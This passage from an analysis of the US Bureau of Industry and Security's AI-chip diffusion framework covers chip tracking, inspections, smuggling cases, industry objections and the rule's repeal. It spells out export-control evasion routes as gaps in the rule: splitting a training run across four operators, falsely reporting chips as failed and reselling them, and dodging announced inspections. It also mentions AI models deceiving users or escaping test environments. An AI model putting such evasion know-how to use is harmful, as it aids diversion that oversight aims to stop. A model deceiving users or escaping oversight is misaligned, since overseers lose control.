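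A customer could also divide a training run among operators, for example by renting 8,000 H100s for three months from each of four operators in turn and moving the unfinished model from one to the next. At 40 percent of peak speed, the whole run would reach about 10^26 operations. The unfinished weights would need no license until the total passed the threshold. Each operator's records would show too little computing for a controlled model, so only someone who could combine the records of all four would notice.

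Finally, inference can be part of training, because developers often use one model to write training data for another. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, BIS counted the operations spent generating that data toward the total. If the data-generating model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too. A customer could buy ordinary inference in Malaysia, save the output and train on it elsewhere. The operator could not tell from its own logs that the permitted inference had become part of a controlled training run.

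## Chip tracking, reporting and inspection

Customer screening does not address the removal of chips from a data center. BIS used eight paragraphs of Supplement 10 to cover where the chips were, how the company accounted for them and what happened if it broke its commitments.

### From the supplier to the data center

Under paragraph 16, a VEU and its chip supplier had to agree on a shipment security plan. It had to include:

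- the use of "validated" shipping companies;
- a chain of custody, meaning a record of who held the goods at every handover;
- measures against theft and tampering;
- an inspection and inventory on arrival;
- a report to BIS within 30 days of any theft, loss or tampering.

Suppose a VEU orders 1,000 servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan for a site in Malaysia. The manufacturer seals the crates and lists the serial numbers. The airline, warehouse and trucking company each sign for the crates, and staff at the data center check the seals and count the servers. If 20 are missing, the signatures show who last held all 1,000. Tracking custody through intermediaries filled a gap in the 2024 rule, where BIS mentioned intermediaries only in the preamble.

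The VEU was responsible for the chips in transit, even if the seller still owned them and had hired the shipping company, so it would have needed a purchase contract that gave it a say over shipping. BIS did not explain who validated shipping companies, or whether the chain began at the chip factory or at the company that built the servers.

The 30-day deadline for reporting a theft was too long to help recover stolen hardware. A thief can fly a pallet of servers through two countries in a weekend, and customs officers can stop the shipment only if they learn of the theft quickly. BIS also did not specify whether the 30 days ran from the theft or from its discovery.

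### The twice-yearly count

Once the chips had arrived, the VEU had to include them in a "complete facility-specific chip accounting", due each February 1 and August 1 under paragraph 10. The 2024 rule had already required an inventory, but the new count also covered the VEU's parents and subsidiaries. It had to explain losses, damage, failures, relocations and resales, and include chips still waiting for installation. An inspector could use it to test whether

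chips bought = installed + awaiting installation + failed, lost, moved or resold.

If a company had bought 20,000 chips and reported 18,600 installed, 900 in storage and 350 failed, BIS could ask about the other 150.

Chip failures are the easiest entry to falsify because a large site loses some chips to ordinary faults every year. An operator could report 200 working chips as broken and sell them for about $5 million, at $25,000 each. For a National VEU, the false report would also have freed room under its quota for replacement chips.

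The count had two other weaknesses. BIS asked for quantities and types but not serial numbers, so a company with two sites could have moved servers between them and counted them twice. BIS also appears to have made a drafting error in the part that asked for the chips in each data center, which it limited to destinations "except" countries of concern and "countries not listed" as partner countries. Read literally, this required details for Japan and Germany but not for Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, where BIS was more worried about diversion. But the requirement opened by calling for a complete accounting, and BIS almost certainly wanted the Malaysian figures. The second part of the requirement, on total computing power, did cover Malaysia.

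Collecting the figures could also have been difficult. A National VEU with a controlling shareholder had to report that shareholder's chips too, and a subsidiary may have no right to demand those figures.

### Moving chips between countries

A Universal VEU had to tell BIS 60 days before it moved chips from one country to another under its authorization. Paragraph 5 required the same notice for data centers in countries the company had not mentioned before. Elsewhere in the framework, BIS required 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site, so the 60-day notice mattered mainly for moves between existing sites.

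BIS could respond by requiring a license for the move or by setting extra conditions for entering the country. This limited its promise to ask Universal applicants for nothing beyond the published conditions. A company could have spent a year preparing a site in Vietnam before learning that BIS had further requirements.

### The location limits

Paragraph 6 limited how a Universal VEU could distribute its chips around the world. The table shows the limits for a company with one million identical chips. The United States counts as a partner country.

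| Limit | Share of total computing power | Maximum number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| All countries outside the partner group | 25 percent | 250,000 |
| Any one country outside the partner group | 7 percent | 70,000 |
| All countries outside the United States (US-headquartered companies only) | 50 percent | 500,000 |

The company would have needed at least four countries outside the partner group to use its full 250,000, because three countries at 70,000 each would take only 210,000. If it was American and used the full amount, it could have put another 250,000 in countries such as Japan and Britain, and would have had to keep the remaining 500,000 in the United States.

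The 7 percent limit was generous to the largest companies. A company with one million H100s could have put 70,000 in India, more than the default allocation of about 50,000 for an entire country. A company with 20,000 chips could have put only 1,400 there.

BIS measured the shares in TPP, so faster chips counted for more. Suppose a company owned 800,000 older chips and 200,000 newer ones that were each four times as powerful. Its total would equal 1.6 million older chips, and it could have sent a quarter of that outside the partner group, as either 400,000 older chips or 100,000 newer ones. The limit therefore gave companies a reason to keep their newest chips at home and send older ones abroad.

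The 25 percent limit also meant that every chip outside the partner group needed three inside it. If *H* is the computing power in partner countries, the most the company could place elsewhere is

*H* ÷ 3.

Much of *H* would be in the United States. Domestic sales need no export license and leave no export record, so BIS would have depended on the company's own figure. A company with 750,000 chips in the United States that claimed 900,000 would have raised its limit abroad from 250,000 to 300,000.

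A company could also have exceeded 25 percent without moving any chips. If it retired 100,000 old chips in Texas, the 250,000 abroad would become 27.8 percent of the remaining 900,000. BIS barred companies from *transferring or installing* more than the limit, so the company probably would not have breached it until it sent another chip abroad. BIS avoided some of this difficulty with the 50 percent limit by measuring compliance on the two reporting dates, though a company could then have exceeded the limit between them.

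These limits are operating conditions. A company with 8 percent of its chips in Switzerland would have broken the rules without giving any barred party easier access to the chips. The best security argument for the limits is that they capped the share of its chips a company could lose if one country's government became hostile or its enforcement collapsed.

### Retirement and disposal

A chip too old to justify its electricity cost in Virginia may still be valuable to a buyer in China who cannot get a better one. Paragraph 17 required "verifiable" procedures for sanitizing and disposing of chips, so that the chips did not enable prohibited activities or help anyone exceed a cap. Sanitizing usually means erasing data beyond recovery, which protects the former customers but does not stop the next owner from using the chip.

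BIS did not say what would count as verification. An operator could have filmed each chip being destroyed, with its serial number visible, or accepted a certificate from a recycling company. The certificate is much weaker evidence, because a dishonest recycler can issue one and sell the chips. Because paragraph 10 did not require serial numbers, BIS would also have struggled to match a chip found in Shenzhen to one that an operator had reported as scrap.

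### Self-reporting and loss of status

Paragraph 11 required a VEU to monitor its own compliance continuously and tell BIS if "any requirements have not been met". BIS set no deadline for reporting and no minimum level of seriousness, so a missed guard shift would have triggered the same duty to report as a missing server. Companies might have sent BIS so many trivial notices that officials missed the important ones.

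The VEU also had to cooperate with audits of its records and facilities. It had to keep those records for five years, which is not long in export enforcement. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, reported that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. If investigators learned of a diversion two years after it happened, the company could lawfully discard the relevant records before the case closed, unless BIS had requested them first.

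Paragraph 19 let BIS revoke VEU status in one country or worldwide, deny chip allocations and export licenses, and seek other penalties under US law. Revocation in one country suited a problem at one site, such as a Malaysian subsidiary that failed to report a theft. Worldwide revocation was a severe threat to a cloud company that depended on new chips every year, and the review committee could impose it by majority vote without waiting for a criminal case.

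Revoking an authorization stops future deliveries but does not recover chips the company already has. It deters a company that expects to keep buying but would not deter one that meant to obtain 30,000 chips, sell them and close.

A compliant VEU could also lose its status and its supply. Paragraph 12 required an arrangement between the US and host governments for National VEUs. If either government withdrew, for example during a trade dispute, BIS could revoke the status of National VEUs in that country and stop Universal VEUs from operating there.

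### How many inspectors BIS had

BIS has export control officers at US embassies and consulates who visit foreign companies to confirm that goods are where they should be. BIS calls these visits end-use checks. The figures below cover everything BIS controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

| Period | Officials abroad | End-use checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2022 and 2023 | 11 officers and one analyst | 2,988 over the two years |
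| Fiscal year 2024 | 11 officers, as of 2025 | More than 1,400, in 60 countries |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 11 or 12 officers | 1,840, in 73 countries |
| July 2026 | 25 officials | No figure yet |
| Fiscal year 2027, as requested | 65 officials | No figure yet |

The figures for the first period come from the Inspector General's audit and BIS's reply to it. Those for 2024 come from the findings in a 2025 House bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki. According to the bill, dozens of countries had no assigned officer. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that BIS had 12 officers and wanted 30. In July 2026, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, asked Congress to pay for an increase from 25 to 65 enforcement officials overseas (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* describes the 40 additional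 officials as export control officers, so these counts are probably comparable with the earlier ones.

BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 adds that 1,786 of the 1,840 checks took place after shipment and that export control officers made about 88 percent of all checks. That is about 135 checks for each of the 12 officers, or more than one every two working days, including travel. Kessler told Congress that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term plan for the staff it needed.

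The Inspector General was most critical of how BIS chose sites to visit and documented its checks. Specialists in Washington chose sites by searching millions of shipping records by hand, which one senior BIS official compared to finding a needle in a haystack. One specialist looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 had no supporting documents in BIS's tracking system. For seven of those, the specialists could not find even the trip report.

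Follow-up was also inconsistent. Officers could not complete 94 checks, for instance because they could not find the company. Specialists never put 15 of those companies on an internal watch list, and added another 19 only after the auditors asked.

The audit also found that checks reached less than 1 percent of exported items. BIS objected that most US exports are outside its authority and that many, such as farm goods, pose no security risk. The objection is fair, and the percentage is not very informative about data centers. BIS also noted that almost 20 percent of its Russia-related checks had unfavorable results, which suggests that officers were visiting some of the right places. But it rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, and without that number it cannot easily show that it has enough inspectors.

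### What an inspection could establish

Checking a small group of VEUs would have been much easier than searching all of world trade, because BIS would have known the companies, their sites and their declared stock. If ten VEUs had ten foreign sites each, visiting every site once a year would have taken 100 checks, about 5 percent of the 2025 total. Even 12 officers could have managed that if BIS had made it a priority, though they would have had to travel to countries without an officer.

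Nor would inspectors have needed to count every chip. Suppose a site declares 50,000 chips in 6,250 servers of eight chips each. Inspectors choose *n* servers at random from the list and ask to see them. If *m* of the *N* declared servers are missing, the chance that the inspectors notice nothing is roughly

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*.

If 62 servers are missing, about 1 percent of the total, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. At a minute each, checking the sample takes five hours. If only six are missing, inspectors would need to check about 2,500 to have the same chance, which would take about a working week.

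On-site checks work only if the operator cannot prepare for them. The Inspector General describes specialists notifying the foreign government, the company or both before a check, which would give a dishonest operator time to borrow servers from another site. Inspectors would also need a list of serial numbers and a way to read them from the chips themselves, since anyone can copy a label. BIS could have asked for such a list under paragraph 11, but requiring one in every count would have been better.

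Refusing an inspection would at least have put a VEU's supply of chips at risk, because it would have broken paragraph 11. An ordinary buyer that refuses one risks extra scrutiny of its future purchases, and the audit shows that BIS did not always impose even that.

The percentages in paragraph 6 would have been harder to check, because they depended on the fleets of whole corporate groups. Transit and disposal leave little for an inspector to see afterwards. For these, BIS would have relied on paperwork and specialists to read it. BIS would presumably have kept the records in the same system where evidence from Russia-related checks went missing, unless it built a new one. In 2026 Kessler also requested 38 more positions for engineers and technical experts, which suggests BIS was short of people who could assess technical evidence.

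### Smuggling cases in 2025 and 2026

Most known chip-smuggling cases involve buyers and intermediaries who allegedly obtained chips through false paperwork. In August 2025, US authorities arrested two Chinese nationals accused of using a company in El Monte, California, to send China tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, including H100s, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025). CyberScoop reported that prosecutors announced another smuggling case in December 2025, on the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

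The largest case became public in March 2026, when prosecutors accused three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to export $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. At $300,000 each, that would be about 8,300 servers, or some 66,000 chips if each server held eight. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

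Authorities in Southeast Asia have also brought charges. *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026) reported new charges against four people and four companies over servers that may have contained controlled Nvidia chips. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

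The US investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, shows how slowly such cases can move. According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. US officials visited the company with local police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, 17 months after the visit, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

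US authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted advanced chips to China. The company says it takes its export obligations seriously and has cooperated. Singapore police concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence of an offense by its former chief executive. Evertiq cites reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed has now hired a US law firm to fully inventory the chips.

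In their joint statement on Megaspeed, the Commerce and Justice Departments counted 17 people charged in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations since the Trump administration took office. That count is a minimum because it excludes foreign prosecutions and undiscovered schemes. The scale of smuggling remains in dispute, and in June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the accuracy of Nvidia's public statements about diversion to China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

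BIS never enforced Supplement 10, so none of these cases tests it directly. Twice-yearly counts would have helped with a company like Megaspeed, if it had been a VEU, because officials would have had its purchase figures without asking Nvidia and could have compared them with the servers at its sites. But a front company planning to ship its servers to China would have had little reason to apply for a status that brought ownership checks and inspections. It would have tried to buy through ordinary licenses or the exception for small orders instead.

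## How far the requirements went beyond preventing diversion

A front company that planned to ship its servers to China would have avoided VEU status, so most of the burden of Supplement 10 would have fallen on companies with no such plans. That burden is easiest to defend where it made diversion harder. One way to sort the 19 paragraphs is to ask whether chips or computing power would have been more likely to reach a barred party if BIS had dropped a given paragraph.

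The answers below judge each paragraph as if no other rule covered the same ground. Otherwise paragraph 4, which bans unapproved transfers to barred parties, would not count as helping to prevent diversion, because the general license requirements already forbid most of the same transfers. The answers also include small effects, so guard patrols count even if burglars rarely steal chips for China.

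| Group | Paragraph | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 2. Military and intelligence ties | A military research partner could obtain computing time |
| Diversion | 4. Transfer of chips | Bans handing chips to barred parties |
| Diversion | 5. Notice of moves between countries | Lets BIS stop a move to a risky destination |
| Diversion | 10. Chip accounting | Missing chips can show up in the count |
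| Diversion | 13. Ownership | A barred owner could direct chips to itself |
| Diversion | 16. Transit | Chips can disappear on the way to the site |
| Diversion | 17. Disposal | Retired chips still have buyers in China |
| Diversion | 18. Personnel | An insider could open accounts or remove servers |
| Mixed | 1. Track record | Covers compliance with export law, but also respect for human rights |
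| Mixed | 3. Foreign technology ties | Reports expose barred shareholders, but the investment rules do not concern chips |
| Mixed | 7. Training of large models | Blocks large training runs for Chinese customers, but also for Indian ones |
| Mixed | 9. Prohibited uses | Keeps out Chinese military users, but also limits what permitted customers do |
| Mixed | 11. Monitoring and records | Supports conditions of both kinds |
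| Mixed | 12. Certification | Vetting screens out barred applicants, but status also depends on diplomatic relations |
| Mixed | 14. Baseline security | Guards and inventories protect chips, while backup power protects the service |
| Mixed | 15. AI cybersecurity | Usage logs can expose barred renters, while the weight limits protect models |
| Mixed | 19. Enforcement | Penalties back conditions of both kinds |
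| Operation of the business | 6. Location limits | Fix shares of computing power, whoever uses it |
| Operation of the business | 8. Weight storage | Weights are neither chips nor computing power |

Eight paragraphs of Supplement 10 deal only with diversion, two deal only with other matters, and nine mix the two. Most of the requirements that go beyond diversion are clauses in the mixed paragraphs. To limit the supplement to preventing diversion, BIS would therefore have had to edit within paragraphs rather than delete whole ones, removing the investment rules, the limits on where companies could train models and the human-rights duties.

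Paragraph 18 belongs in the diversion group, although it would exclude an engineer because of a single summer job at Huawei. Including a paragraph in this group does not mean that BIS drafted it well.

### Model weights

Paragraph 8 and the last part of paragraph 15 went beyond preventing diversion, but that classification is awkward because a thief who copies a finished model gets what the chips were used to produce. For a model at the 10^26 threshold, one theft could be worth as much to a barred developer as two months' use of a whole country's default allocation. BIS also said that weights are easy to copy and send, and that it would be difficult to stop them from spreading after a single leak.

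Someone who stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wrote that China remained short of computing power for running models at scale. Stolen weights would therefore save a Chinese company the cost of training, but the company could not serve as many users as the original owner.

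Model weights also had their own license requirement, which would have remained if BIS had dropped paragraph 8 from the chip conditions. Paragraph 8 could defensibly be grouped with the requirements that prevent diversion if weights are counted alongside chips, but it keeps models rather than chips from barred parties.

### Human rights, location and suppliers

The human-rights clause in paragraph 9 goes beyond preventing diversion because it applies even to customers whom BIS would otherwise let a data center serve, such as the police ministry of a country under no embargo. It could count as a diversion rule if diversion meant any use that the authorization did not allow, but under that definition BIS could turn any condition into a diversion rule by writing it as a ban. The clause is easier to defend as part of export policy, since BIS had justified the chip controls since 2022 partly by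 the use of AI to monitor citizens.

The location limits in paragraph 6 plausibly did reduce diversion. Harithas describes the framework as a way to shrink the global flow of computing power so that less surplus could reach China, because officials could not police every site. BIS also held that exports to any country raise the risk of theft or diversion, even exports to a vetted company in an allied country.

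However, paragraph 6 limited shares, not quantities. A company that grew from one million chips to two million could have doubled its chips outside the partner countries, from 250,000 to 500,000, without breaking any limit. If BIS had wanted to cap the number of chips at risk, it could have set absolute ceilings, as it did for National VEUs.

The limits make more sense as a way to keep AI infrastructure at home. The White House said it was essential not to "offshore" the technology. Senators Warren and Rounds (2025) later asked the Trump administration to write a replacement rule that kept incentives for companies to hold most of their computing power in the United States. At first the limits would have constrained few companies. Harithas, citing data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-center capacity, and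 the partner countries as a group more than three-quarters.

Paragraph 3 banned both Chinese network equipment and Chinese AI chips, but only the ban on network equipment helps prevent diversion. BIS might have worried that a chip supplier could use an operator's dependence as leverage, for example by withholding spare parts until it got access to the operator's American chips. But a supplier of cooling equipment could do the same, and paragraph 3 did not restrict cooling equipment.

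Competition with Chinese industry explains the choice better. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of US AI policy by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes VEU status as a way to compel emerging AI hubs to align with US standards. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, written for the research organization RAND, Heim's (2025) guiding question was whether export controls could create a US-led global AI ecosystem, a much larger aim than keeping chips out of China.

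### No conditions on model safety

None of the 19 paragraphs explicitly addresses whether a model is safe. BIS did not require VEUs or their customers to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. It also did not require anyone to report that a model had deceived its users or escaped from a test environment, or to publish a safety framework, in which a developer commits to taking specific precautions as its models become more capable.

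Paragraph 15 comes closest to a requirement on model safety, because it made the NSA's guidance on deploying AI systems binding, and that guidance recommends testing. But the guidance is about protecting the deployed system from attackers, and the reporting duties cover missing chips, tampering and unmet conditions. An operator could therefore have run a dangerous model on a well-secured system and still complied in full.

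This is odd given that BIS discussed at length in the preamble what models might do. It cited intelligence assessments that they could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and it quoted a presidential memorandum warning that harm could occur "even without malicious intent". It also said that one benefit of letting the technology spread in stages was having time to understand each generation of models and develop safety measures before the weights and largest clusters spread. But it did not require anyone to use the time this way.

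BIS also noted that anyone holding a model's weights can more easily remove the safeguards its developer built in. The rules on weights would have protected those safeguards, but Supplement 10 did not require anyone to build them. The AI Safety Institute, the government's body for evaluating advanced models, had only a narrow role in the framework. It was to judge, with the Department of Energy, which published model was the most powerful, because BIS did not control closed models weaker than that one.

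BIS probably omitted a testing requirement partly because of the limits of export law. BIS regulates items that move to foreign countries or foreign persons, and such a requirement would have applied mainly to American developers training models at home. But those limits don't fully explain the omission, since BIS regulated a VEU's investments in Shanghai, which are no more closely connected to the chips than testing is.

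### BIS's stated reasons

In the preamble, BIS justified the security conditions mostly as a group. It said they would protect models stored in places with a higher risk of diversion and reduce the risk that chips would be diverted. BIS summed up the aim as protecting both from "diversion or misuse", and misuse is a broader term than diversion. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had already used similarly broad language about "trusted ecosystems" for the responsible use of chips.

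BIS also cited US technological leadership as a justification. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of most of its powers, US leadership in science and technology is a matter of national security. BIS reasoned that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and might need to store models there to serve foreign customers well, so it wanted a way for them to expand safely. The location limits and the human-rights clause fall within BIS's stated purposes when leadership and misuse are considered along with diversion.

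But BIS gave little reasoning for particular paragraphs. It did not explain how it chose the 75, 50 and 7 percent limits. Nor did it say in the preamble why a foreign data-center owner should follow American investment rules or stop depending on Chinese AI chips. The 2018 act requires BIS to tailor controls to core technologies that pose a serious threat, so a company could reasonably have asked for those explanations.

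BIS said almost nothing about cost. It expected the whole framework to produce 800 more submissions and reused the standard time estimates for its forms, including less than a minute for keeping records for five years. These estimates cover paperwork but not guards, auditors or replacement switches. BIS did not analyze the effect on small businesses, and did not have to, because the law exempted the rule from the usual notice-and-comment procedure.

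### The argument for going beyond chips

In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic urged the administration to keep and strengthen the framework, and warned that delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Anthropic also wanted American firms to build the coming AI infrastructure in America. It compared AI with semiconductors, where the US share of world production fell from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this position because it sells access to closed models, which the rules on weights would have protected, and does not sell chips.

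Harithas, who warned that the framework might be too heavy-handed, described it as going beyond hardware to address cloud computing and the theft of model weights. A developer in China that cannot buy chips can rent them, or steal a model that someone else has trained, so closing one route makes the others more valuable. If a ban doubles the price of a smuggled chip, for instance, renting the same chip in Malaysia becomes relatively cheap. Rules on customers, logs and weights can therefore support the chip ban even where they do not protect the hardware.

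This is a good argument for a stricter rule on remote access than the one BIS wrote. Supplement 10 regulated a VEU's investments and switches in detail but allowed most renting of computing power by ordinary Chinese companies, which supporters of broad conditions had the most reason to prevent.

Supporters could also point out that companies could use ordinary licenses instead of becoming VEUs, and that those who accepted the conditions got far more chips in return. But the choice was not entirely free, because BIS had also set the terms of the alternative, and it wrote that the country allocations would "encourage" companies to meet the conditions for VEU status.

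### Objections from industry

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) received 67 public comments on the framework. One of the most critical came from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of US chip industry revenue. The association doubted that BIS had the resources to enforce the rule and said that Universal VEU status seemed designed to create "a global oligopoly" of large cloud companies at the expense of smaller American ones.

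Harithas found that large cloud companies already had compliance systems that would make many of the requirements routine, which gives some support to the oligopoly charge. The exception for small orders would have helped only buyers of up to about 1,700 H100s a year. An American cloud company that wanted 10,000 for a site in Brazil would have had to either build a security program comparable to Amazon's or compete for a share of Brazil's allocation.

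Oracle, which rents out computing power around the world, objected to the security standard itself. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, its executive vice president, Ken Glueck (2025), wrote that the government had designed FedRAMP High for its own sensitive data, and that most commercial data centers, including the overwhelming majority of those in the United States, did not meet it and had no reason to. Glueck also asked whether every existing data center would have to comply. Paragraph 14 applied to "the VEU's datacenters", which, read literally, could include an American company's sites in Virginia, though BIS probably meant the sites that received chips under the authorization.

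BIS could defend stricter security rules for hardware abroad than at home on the grounds that American police and courts can pursue a server stolen in Ohio, while one stolen abroad may never be recovered. This defense is weaker for model weights, since a hacker can copy them as easily from Virginia as from Johor. RAND has described a dilemma in setting domestic rules, because competitive pressure makes voluntary security commitments look inadequate, but overly strict government requirements could limit innovation. The inconsistency could therefore be as much a reason to raise the domestic standard as to lower the foreign one.

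Glueck was writing about a draft, and the published rule addressed some of the complaints. Glueck expected companies to have 60 days to comply and the public to have no chance to comment. BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the framework and a year for the costly security paragraphs, and it accepted public comments until May.

The Semiconductor Industry Association also predicted that the rule would push foreign customers toward Chinese suppliers, even less advanced ones, as did Glueck. The association pointed to Alibaba's and Huawei's expansion abroad. Switching would have been difficult in the short run. Harithas judged Huawei to be one or two generations behind Nvidia and unable to fill the gap. By Anthropic's figures, Huawei's newest chip did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's.

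Over a longer period the prediction is more plausible. Harithas expected some middle-group countries to build modest AI industries that depended on neither the United States nor China, perhaps around open models, which the framework did not control. The association mainly blamed the national caps, which VEU status would have lifted. The security conditions created a different risk. The companies most likely to refuse them already used Chinese equipment and would have had to pay to replace it, so BIS would have lost oversight of the buyers it had most reason to watch.

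The libertarian Cato Institute argued that American developers need worldwide use of their models because it supplies data for research. This objection was weaker because BIS placed no new restrictions on API access, which is how most foreign customers would have used the models.

Much of industry accepted the main requirements in the diversion group. In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the technology trade group TechNet asked for better verification and ways to monitor the global flow of advanced chips. Glueck wanted the government to learn where the very large installations were, who controlled them and who their customers were. Those requests are close to the chip accounting in paragraph 10, the ownership test in paragraph 13 and the customer lists that BIS had asked for since October 2024.

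### Claims that later events tested

Glueck called worries about diversion "unfounded" because suppliers tightly control the movement of chips. Prosecutions since then are strong evidence against this, especially the allegation that three people conspired to send $2.5 billion of servers to China. Glueck's narrower claim, that nobody could secretly remove large numbers of chips from American cloud companies, has held up better, since the known cases involve front companies, resellers and a Singapore data-center operator. This record supports BIS's decision to trust large American operators with more chips, but makes it harder to justify the extra guards and audits that BIS would have required of them.

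The predictions about burden and lost customers cannot be checked, because Commerce announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the framework (GAO, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). Most of the rule would have required compliance two days later, and the costly security paragraphs eight months later. BIS itself adopted the industry's view. *Letter to Secretary Lutnick re AI* (Alford, 2025), from a member of Congress, quotes the BIS website on the "burdensome new regulatory requirements". BIS changed its view after a change of administration and before any operator had to meet the requirements.

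Anthropic expected the framework to freeze China at the technology level that the rule controlled, which began at a TPP of 4,800 for a single chip. Instead, in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption of denial for some sales to China with case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, if the applicant meets certain conditions. Because exporters can apply to sell H200s in Shanghai, elaborate protection for H200s in Malaysia adds less security. The conditions against diversion keep their full value only for newer chips above the limit.

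BIS began to control remote access in November 2026, a step that the argument for broad conditions supported. The new rule does not show how often barred parties had rented chips. The premise behind the rules on model weights has been tested even less, because the smuggling cases all concern hardware.

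## From the May 2025 announcement to the November 2026 repeal

The diffusion framework was part of US export law for 22 months, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. It took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. BIS (2025) set May 15, 2025 as the main compliance date and January 15, 2026 as the date for paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement 10. Chips shipped before the May deadline could still arrive under the old rules until June 16, as Morrison Foerster noted. In the week of the May deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. It did not remove the text until November 19, 2026.

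### The announcement

The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), dates the announcement to May 12, while GAO dates it to May 13. BIS had told its officers not to enforce the framework and had promised a replacement. It had not yet changed any regulation, although Wiley described the announcement as a rescission.

On May 13, BIS also published two guidance documents and a policy statement on advanced chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS described new warning signs of diversion and recommended checks for sellers to run on their customers. It also warned that some dealings involving companies from countries of concern could put a party on the Entity List even if nobody had broken an export rule.

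This guidance partly overlapped with the diversion conditions in Supplement 10, but it was advice to sellers. A seller that ignored an obvious warning sign might later have struggled to deny knowing about a diversion. Data-center operators, however, had no general duty to count their chips twice a year or send BIS the results.

### Reasons for dropping the framework

BIS called the framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would "stymie American innovation", according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block. BIS promised a much simpler rule that would ensure American dominance in AI.

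The complaint about complexity was fair, since a National VEU had to follow a quota that changed every quarter, a federal cloud-security standard with nine additions, and passages from a Defense Department building manual. But a shorter rule could have kept the chip counts, inspections and ownership checks, so complexity was a better reason to rewrite the conditions than to have none.

Industry had made a similar case before the change of administration. Morrison Foerster reported that chip and AI executives expected the framework to hold back development, and that European Union officials feared losing access to chips. The EU had a particular grievance because it treats its members as a single market, in which a data center in Warsaw can serve customers in Berlin, but only ten of its 27 members were partner countries. A German company could have bought chips for a site in Munich without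 a license or a cap, while a Polish company building in Warsaw would have drawn on Poland's allocation unless it became a VEU.

That objection concerned the list of countries, so the United States could have answered it by adding the other 17 members, but not by improving the security conditions. Adding them would have meant trusting each one to prevent diversion.

*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter article (Gayed, 2026), makes the stronger claim that the framework drove allied governments to negotiate with chip suppliers outside the United States. The article also recommends Nvidia shares. BIS never applied a quota to anyone, so any governments that did negotiate were acting in anticipation of quotas.

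BIS offered little further argument when it repealed the framework in November 2026. In the rule's summary, BIS described the change as formalizing a rescission it had already announced. Its press release on the rule does not mention the repeal.

### Non-enforcement and repeal

When an agency declines to enforce a regulation, the text stays in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the agency can resume enforcement with another announcement. To repeal the regulation, the agency has to publish a rule that deletes or replaces the text. Supplement 10, as BIS wrote it in January 2025, was still in the published regulations on August 26, 2026, more than 15 months after the May 2025 announcement.

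BIS published its affiliates rule, which covers firms owned by blacklisted companies, on September 30, 2025 and later suspended it, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. BIS gave an end date for that suspension in the Federal Register, but when it promised something simpler than the diffusion framework, it gave no date.

This was acceptable to most exporters. A supplier with an order from a Polish company could ship without a license, as it had before the framework. If a later administration had tried to penalize it, the supplier would have had a strong defense, because BIS had publicly said it would not enforce the requirement.

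Other businesses had more trouble. For example, a bank lending to the Polish company might have required it to obey all US export law. The bank's lawyers would have had to decide whether the loan was in default, because the regulations required a license but BIS had said publicly that it would not enforce that requirement.

VEU status would have been useful to a data-center operator in the United Arab Emirates, whose suppliers still needed licenses under the 2023 rules. But BIS had replaced the October 2024 version of Data Center VEU with the Universal and National classes, and now said it would not enforce the rule that created them. The operator could not tell which conditions BIS would apply, or whether it would consider an application at all.

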